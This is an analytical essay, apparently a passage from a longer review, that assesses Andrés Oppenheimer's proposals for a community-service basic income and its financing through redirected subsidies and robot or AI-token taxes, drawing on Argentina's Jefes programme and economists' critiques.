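If ten million people worked a total of 50 million hours a week in supervised groups of 20, they would need 2.5 million hours of supervision, or about 62,500 supervisors working 40 hours each. At $50,000 a year each, the supervisors would cost about $3.1 billion, roughly 5% of the $60 billion paid to participants. That is a large organisation, but the cost isn't prohibitive, so Regalia's worry about money may be overdone for this kind of work.

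Oppenheimer's answer underestimates the work involved. Each supervisor would be responsible for 160 people a week, which is a full-time job that a park keeper couldn't do alongside their usual work. Somebody would also have to provide tools and insurance, find enough useful work, and decide who was too ill to do it. Tutoring is harder to organise, because tutors don't work in groups of 20. Somebody has to match them with children and check that they can teach and are safe to leave alone with a child.

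False signatures are a bigger problem than Oppenheimer acknowledges. A lawyer who values her time at $50 an hour would save $13,000 worth of time a year by skipping the tutoring, so she could offer a poor family far more than a few dollars for a false signature. The family might well be better off, but the child would lose the lessons. The most educated people, who are supposed to do the tutoring, would often gain the most from paying to skip it.

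Poorer participants would face a different risk. If a park keeper's signature is worth $6,000 a year to a participant, the park keeper could ask for a share of the money, and a local party that appoints the park keepers could ask for votes. Oppenheimer has already complained about political handouts whose conditions exist only on paper, and his own scheme would rely heavily on paperwork.

### Participation income and Argentina's experiment

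The British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a broader version of this idea, called participation income, in the 1990s. It would go to people who worked, studied, trained, looked for a job, cared for a child or an elderly relative, or did recognised voluntary work, with exceptions for people who were ill or disabled. Atkinson thought voters would be more likely to accept a basic income if recipients contributed something to society. Most people would have qualified through what they were already doing, whereas Oppenheimer's scheme would apparently require another five hours of community service even from people who work full-time and have children.

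Atkinson's version counts a wide range of activities, which makes it fairer but harder to run. Jurgen De Wispelaere and Lindsay Stirton set out the administrative case against it in 2007. Officials would have to define all these activities and then check them, including some that happen in private. To confirm that a man looks after his mother, for example, they would have to visit or take his word for it. Strict checks would be expensive and intrusive, and would probably exclude some people who deserved the money. If the checks were weak, almost everyone would qualify, and the scheme would be close to a basic income with added paperwork.

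Oppenheimer doesn't mention that Argentina, where he was born, had already tried paying people for community work on a large scale. In 2002, when unemployment there passed 20%, the government created Jefes y Jefas de Hogar ("male and female heads of household"). It paid 150 pesos a month, then worth roughly $50, to unemployed heads of household with children. In return, they had to do about 20 hours a week of community work, training or study. Local governments and community groups organised much of the work, which included cooking in soup kitchens and repairing schools. Within about a year, the programme had around two million participants.

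Emanuela Galasso and Martin Ravallion, economists at the World Bank, compared participants with similar applicants who hadn't yet joined. They found that the programme reduced unemployment and extreme poverty, and partly compensated many people who had lost income in the crisis. But as many participants would otherwise have been outside the labour force as would have been unemployed. Many participants didn't meet the official criteria, and many people who did got nothing. Critics also accused local politicians and protest organisations of using places in the programme to reward supporters.

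Argentina's Jefes programme is better evidence for Oppenheimer's proposal than anything in his chapter on the brain. It shows that a Latin American government can find work for two million people quickly, even in a financial collapse. It also supports Regalia, because the government had much more trouble deciding who qualified than handing out the money. But Jefes was an emergency programme for people with no other income, so we can learn little from it about asking a whole population to serve indefinitely. In 2009 Argentina introduced a child allowance for families without formal jobs, which required school attendance and health checks but no work from the parents.

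### How much of a proposal is it?

A universal basic income by definition comes with no duty to work, so a payment that people must earn isn't one. Oppenheimer uses the name anyway, and he is vague about the duty. He first talks about asking people to serve, then about whether countries could demand it, and at one point about lessons required by law. He never explains what would happen to someone who refused. The scheme would be a universal basic income with an appeal for volunteers if they kept the money, but a narrow participation income if they lost it. In that case, people too depressed or disorganised to turn up would be among the first to lose the payment.

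Oppenheimer doesn't commit firmly to the proposal. In a subheading he calls a wage for community service "a good option", but in the text he says only that the idea would be worth considering seriously. He adds that it wouldn't be simple, and that countries will have to try new answers however complicated they look at first. His caution fits the *New York Journal of Books* review, which describes the book as not intended to be prescriptive.

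In a 2020 column for *The Miami Herald* about remote work and robots, Oppenheimer argued that the pandemic would bring forward changes he had expected over the decade, because robots and automated tills don't catch viruses. He still thought that technology would create new opportunities and that people would continue to live longer and better. But he warned of greater inequality, and expected the transition to be "brutally quick and, often, traumatic". He didn't mention a basic income, community service or any other support for people affected by the transition.

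## Paying for it: redirected subsidies and a tax on robots

Oppenheimer suggests two ways to pay for a basic income but gives no total for either. Latin American governments could redirect the money they spend on keeping electricity, water and transport cheap. Governments anywhere could also tax robots, an idea he takes from Bill Gates.

### Cheap water for swimming pools

A government that holds down the price of water for everyone gives the most help to whoever uses the most, and none to families without piped water. Oppenheimer compares a millionaire who has an Olympic pool with an indigenous person below the poverty line who pays the same price per litre. An Olympic pool holds about 2.5 million litres, so a poor household using 300 litres a day would need almost 23 years to get as much subsidised water as the millionaire gets by filling the pool once.

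Oppenheimer reports that many economists, whom he doesn't name, think these subsidies cost more than a universal basic payment would. The Venezuelan columnist Moisés Naím (2018) makes the more modest claim that a basic income would be very expensive, but that governments could reduce the cost by using it to replace inefficient subsidies.

Argentina is a favorable case for the idea because its subsidies were unusually large. At their height, around 2014, energy and transport subsidies cost roughly 4% of GDP. Shared equally, that money would have given each Argentine about $500 a year at the official exchange rate, or a little over $40 a month, when the minimum wage was around $500 a month. Paying only adults would have raised the monthly sum to about $60. By the time Oppenheimer's book came out, Mauricio Macri's government had cut the subsidies by about half. The unnamed economists' claim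 can therefore be true only of a very small basic income.

Recipients wouldn't gain the whole payment either, because their bills would go up. A family that received $40 and paid $25 more for electricity and buses would be $15 better off.

Regalia told Oppenheimer that governments should ideally redirect the money to the poorest. If the same 4% of GDP had gone only to the poorest fifth of Argentines, each would have received about $200 a month, enough to change how they lived. But that payment would be income-tested, so a bank clerk who had just lost her job to software might not qualify.

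Iran tried something close to the universal version in December 2010. Its government sharply raised the price of fuel, electricity and bread, and paid almost everyone about $45 a month in compensation. Because the payment stayed the same in rials, inflation erased more than half its value within four years. Ending subsidies without a broad payment can be even harder. Ecuador's government abolished its fuel subsidies in October 2019 and restored them after less than two weeks of protests.

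### What a taxed robot would pay

*Bill Gates* (Delaney, 2017) reproduces the interview with the news site Quartz in which Gates proposed taxing robots. Gates said that a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work pays income and social security taxes, so one would expect a robot doing the same work to be taxed "at a similar level". The money could help displaced workers move into jobs that need human empathy, such as looking after elderly people, teaching smaller classes and helping children with special needs.

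Oppenheimer introduces Gates's robot tax as a way to finance a universal basic income or some other social insurance, but Gates didn't mention a basic income in the interview. He wanted governments to pay for more care and teaching, which is closer to McAfee and Brynjolfsson's view that people need work. Oppenheimer also leaves out Gates's willingness to slow automation, the part of the proposal that economists disliked most.

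At 2026 federal rates, a single American with no children who earns $50,000 owes about $3,800 in income tax after the standard deduction. Payroll taxes add $7,650, half of it from the employer, for a total of roughly $11,500. If each robot replaced one such worker and were taxed the same amount, the revenue could give that worker a basic income of $6,000 a year, the amount Stockton paid, and nearly cover a second person's.

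The sums work because the revenue grows with the number of displaced workers, whereas the cost of a universal payment grows with the number of adults. The United States has about 270 million adults, so paying each of them $6,000 a year would cost $1.6 trillion annually. Raising that from a robot tax would require about 141 million robots, each replacing a worker earning $50,000, in a country with about 160 million jobs. If robots replaced one worker in ten, the tax would raise about $184 billion a year, or $57 a month for each adult.

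A robot tax may not fully fund even the payment to displaced workers. When a worker loses a job, the government loses the $11,500 in tax that was helping to pay for pensions, health care and other spending. A robot tax replaces that revenue, as Gates pointed out, but it provides extra money only if the worker finds another job and starts paying tax again. Gates hoped that many would move into care and teaching. But if the government hired a displaced worker as a carer on $50,000, the robot's tax would cover only about a quarter of the cost, even after counting the taxes the carer paid.

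### What the critics said

Oppenheimer doesn't quote a critic of Gates in this passage or give his own verdict before moving on to badly paid work on internet platforms. Yet Gates's idea had already met plenty of opposition, some of it on practical grounds.

Robots are hard to define. During the interview, Gates wondered what to call a machine that takes orders in a restaurant. The World Economic Forum's *Taxing robots won't work, says Yanis Varoufakis* (2017) describes a farmer who replaces his harvester driver with a robot. Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, predicts that a fixed tax on robots would lead manufacturers to build the artificial intelligence into the harvester. The farmer would then own no robot, and the driver would still be out of work. Marwala (2018), in *On Robot Revolution and Taxation*, concludes that taxing robots amounts to raising corporate tax. Governments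 already tax the profits that robots earn, as the Inter-American Development Bank points out, so the question is whether they tax those profits too lightly compared with labour.

Other critics worried about investment. *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (Pringle, 2026) quotes the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, who called Gates "seriously astray" in 2017 and described the tax as "protectionism against progress". Summers asked why anyone would single out robots when boarding-pass kiosks and word processors save labour too. He wanted governments to share out the gains from economic growth instead of holding growth back. Robert Seamans of New York University said that robots help some workers do their jobs, so taxing robots could reduce hiring and wages.

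Naím rejected robot taxes as "digital protectionism" and a very bad idea, arguing that countries that discourage new technology lose competitiveness. Oppenheimer's chapter partly supports this objection. He notes that China and South Korea are buying industrial robots quickly to stay competitive, and says that most of Latin America has fallen asleep. A government that took this warning seriously would hesitate to make robots more expensive.

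### The case for a small, temporary tax

Economists who study optimal taxation usually advise against taxing the things firms use in production, because such taxes reduce output. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2017), Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro found an exception. Their model, revised in 2020, has two kinds of worker. Robots replace those who do routine work and make the others more productive, so cheaper robots widen the pay gap.

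The government in the model wants to help routine workers, but it can see only what people earn, not what kind of work they do. If it is too generous to people on low incomes, highly paid workers can cut their hours and claim the same help. A robot tax narrows the pay gap, which makes this less tempting, so the government can give routine workers more.

The best tax in the model is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next, 0.6% in the one after that, and zero from then on. The tax helps people who are too far into their careers to change occupation. It is no longer justified once they retire, because younger people can train for work that robots don't do. According to the Inter-American Development Bank, an industrial robot cost about $44,000 on average in 2017, before installation and software, so a 5.1% tax would add about $2,200 to the price. Taxing the robot like a worker earning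 $50,000 would cost its owner more than that every three months.

Rebelo and his colleagues also reject Gates's main reason for the tax. In their model, automation raises output and total tax revenue, so the government has no lost revenue to replace. They favour the tax only because it helps redistribute income.

Their conclusion depends on young people having other work to train for. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, also consider a future in which AI does every essential task better than people can. Software becomes abundant, but the chips and robots it runs on stay scarce, so their owners receive almost all income. Wages shrink towards zero as a share of income, and retraining doesn't help. Growiec and his colleagues argue that governments would have to tax capital to fund a basic income, or give everyone a share of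 the capital.

The robot tax that falls to zero in one model is used to support most of the population in the other. A small temporary tax makes sense if Oppenheimer is right that the disruption from automation will settle down in two or three decades, but it won't be nearly enough if the disruption continues.

### Gates tries again

In an essay published in August 2026 and translated into Italian as *L'era turbolenta dell'AI è arrivata. Le scelte che facciamo ora sono fondamentali*, Gates proposes taxing AI tokens as well as robots. Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that an AI model processes, and AI companies commonly charge by the token. A token tax would therefore cover software that replaces a bookkeeper, which a tax on factory machines would not.

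Gates argues that American tax law encourages employers to choose machines over workers, because they pay payroll tax when they hire someone but can usually deduct the whole cost of a robot at once. He is right about payroll tax, but the deduction is a weaker argument because employers can deduct wages immediately too.

He expects the tax to slow the move away from human labour "a little", and one of his examples suggests why the effect would be small. He imagines a worker on $20 an hour losing a job to a robot that costs $10 an hour. An American on that wage generates about $4.40 an hour in federal income and payroll taxes. Adding that amount would raise the robot's cost to $14.40, still well below the cost of the worker. The tax would raise money from that employer but wouldn't save the job, because it would save jobs only where the robot was slightly cheaper than the worker.

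Gates now answers the economists by accepting that the tax is inefficient, but he says they overlook what work means to people and communities, and that a society made richer by AI can afford some waste. He would spend the money on retraining and a stronger safety net, especially for people who lose jobs, hours or pay, and for the places where they live. As in 2017, he doesn't propose giving the money to everyone. He also wants to exempt uses that make medicine and education cheaper. That exemption could be difficult to administer, because the same model might both help a nurse and replace a receptionist.

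Manufacturing Dive quotes the International Federation of Robotics, a robot industry trade body, as saying that a robot tax would "solve a problem that does not exist" because robots raise productivity and create jobs. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni agrees with Gates about the problem, but in GeekWire he proposes instead taxing labour and capital equally and using the proceeds to fund retraining and top up the pay of people who land in worse jobs. This would avoid the need to define a robot, and the top-up resembles the wage subsidy that McAfee and Brynjolfsson favour.

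Some newer economic research supports Gates. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an argument by Falk and Tsoukalas that a firm saves money by laying people off while other firms lose those people as customers. A tax would make the first firm bear some of that cost. This is close to Martin Ford's worry about lost customers. But Growiec and colleagues expect a token tax to become less effective over time, as AI software becomes cheap and earns a smaller share of income. By their reasoning, Gates's earlier proposal to tax the machines would stay effective longer than his newer one.

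### Profits in another country

For Latin America, the hardest question is who could collect the tax. In De Althaus and Bustamante's *Entrevista a José Ramón López Portillo*, López Portillo, a Mexican writer on technological change, asks whether American companies would also pay the incomes of Peruvians and Mexicans. He thinks a shrinking share of the wealth that technology creates could lift everyone out of poverty, but that nobody has worked out how to organise it.

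The region had few robots to tax when Oppenheimer was writing. The Inter-American Development Bank counted 42,041 industrial robots there at the end of 2017, almost two-thirds of them in Mexico. Taxing each one at the American worker's $11,500 would have raised about $480 million a year, or 75 cents for each person in the region. Wages there are lower, so the real figure would be smaller. Many Latin Americans work informally and pay no income or payroll tax, so under Gates's rule there would be no tax on a robot that replaced one of them.

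Mexico could tax the robots in its car plants, but most belong to multinationals that could put their next robots elsewhere. A country also can't tax robots abroad that take its jobs, such as a robot in Ohio that replaces workers at a factory in Puebla. Oppenheimer gives the example of Adidas, which announced that it would make shoes with robots in Germany and the United States instead of in China. Adidas closed both robotic factories within a few years and passed some of the technology to suppliers in Asia, so this shift has been slower than he expected.

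Software creates a similar problem. If a bank in Lima replaces its clerks with an American AI service, much of the profit goes to the United States. A country can try to attract data centres and tax them, but *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) assumes that the profit from owning the model can be moved to another country regardless of where the servers are.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose collecting a token tax where people use the AI, whoever owns it. A 10% tax on a $1 charge would send 10 cents to the customer's government, so Peru could raise money from a model that ran in Virginia. But they would tax only final consumers and exempt services sold between businesses, to avoid discouraging investment. A bank in Lima that replaced its clerks with AI software would therefore pay no tax on it. They have no settled answer for companies that run a model on their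 own computers, where there is no sale to tax.

A government that closed these gaps would still have to deal with the US government. Canada had planned to tax the revenue of large digital companies, most of them American, but dropped the tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Peru would have much less bargaining power than Canada had.
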